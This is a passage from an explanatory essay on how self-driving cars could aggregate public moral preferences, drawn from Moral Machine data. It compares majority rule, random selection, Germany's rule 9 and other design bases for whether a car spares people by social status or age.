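That calculation assumes people report their weights honestly. If they can misreport, the majority can exaggerate until the average matches its true preferences. The minority can exaggerate too, and there may be no stable outcome. In any stable outcome where each group settles on a fixed answer, the majority wins every dispute. Real groups are less uniform than this, but *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) also reports signs of a bias towards majority opinion in a single model trained on pooled Moral Machine data.

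A car could instead follow the weights of one person drawn at random for each decision. The minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. But the car would sometimes act on the views of the most prejudiced person in the country. Feffer and colleagues conclude that designers should give disadvantaged groups a real voice and let people deliberate, rather than only look for a better formula.

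Their mathematics applies equally to moral values and selfish preferences. But it concerns people who hold a minority *opinion*, who may not be the people at risk. Homeless people might be 1% of the imaginary country's population, so a proportional share of influence would hardly protect them. Paulo and colleagues think majority judgement should normally play a decisive role in public morality, but not when it is directed against an identifiable minority. Their example is a population that is 70% elderly voting on whether cars should save the elderly or the young.

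### What happens to the homeless pedestrian

For the imaginary country, these approaches lead to different cars.

| Basis for the design | What the car does about social status |
|---|---|
| Majority opinion | Spares the executive |
| Forecast of acceptance | Spares the executive if ignoring status would put off enough buyers to cost more lives |
| Germany's rule 9 | Ignores status |
| Screening by ethical theories | Ignores status, except perhaps for people whose death would cost other lives |
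| Fair political procedure | Follows the legislature's decision, within constitutional rights |
| Owners' own settings | Varies from car to car, unless regulators exclude status |

The hardest conflict arises when designers use public values to predict whether people will accept self-driving cars. Designers might believe that favouring executives is wrong and still do it, because otherwise people would keep driving themselves and more would die, perhaps including more homeless people. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would accept this, but a Kantian would not. A government could try to avoid the choice by subsidising cars that ignore status, much as Takaguchi and colleagues suggest subsidising particular crash settings.

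The actual Moral Machine players pose less of a problem, because they favoured executives in the dilemmas but wanted equal treatment when they set the sliders. If the sliders reflect their considered view, a designer who follows the majority will also build a car that ignores status. Age is a harder case. Rule 9 forbids a car to spare a child because of her age, but utilitarians and many members of the public would want it to.
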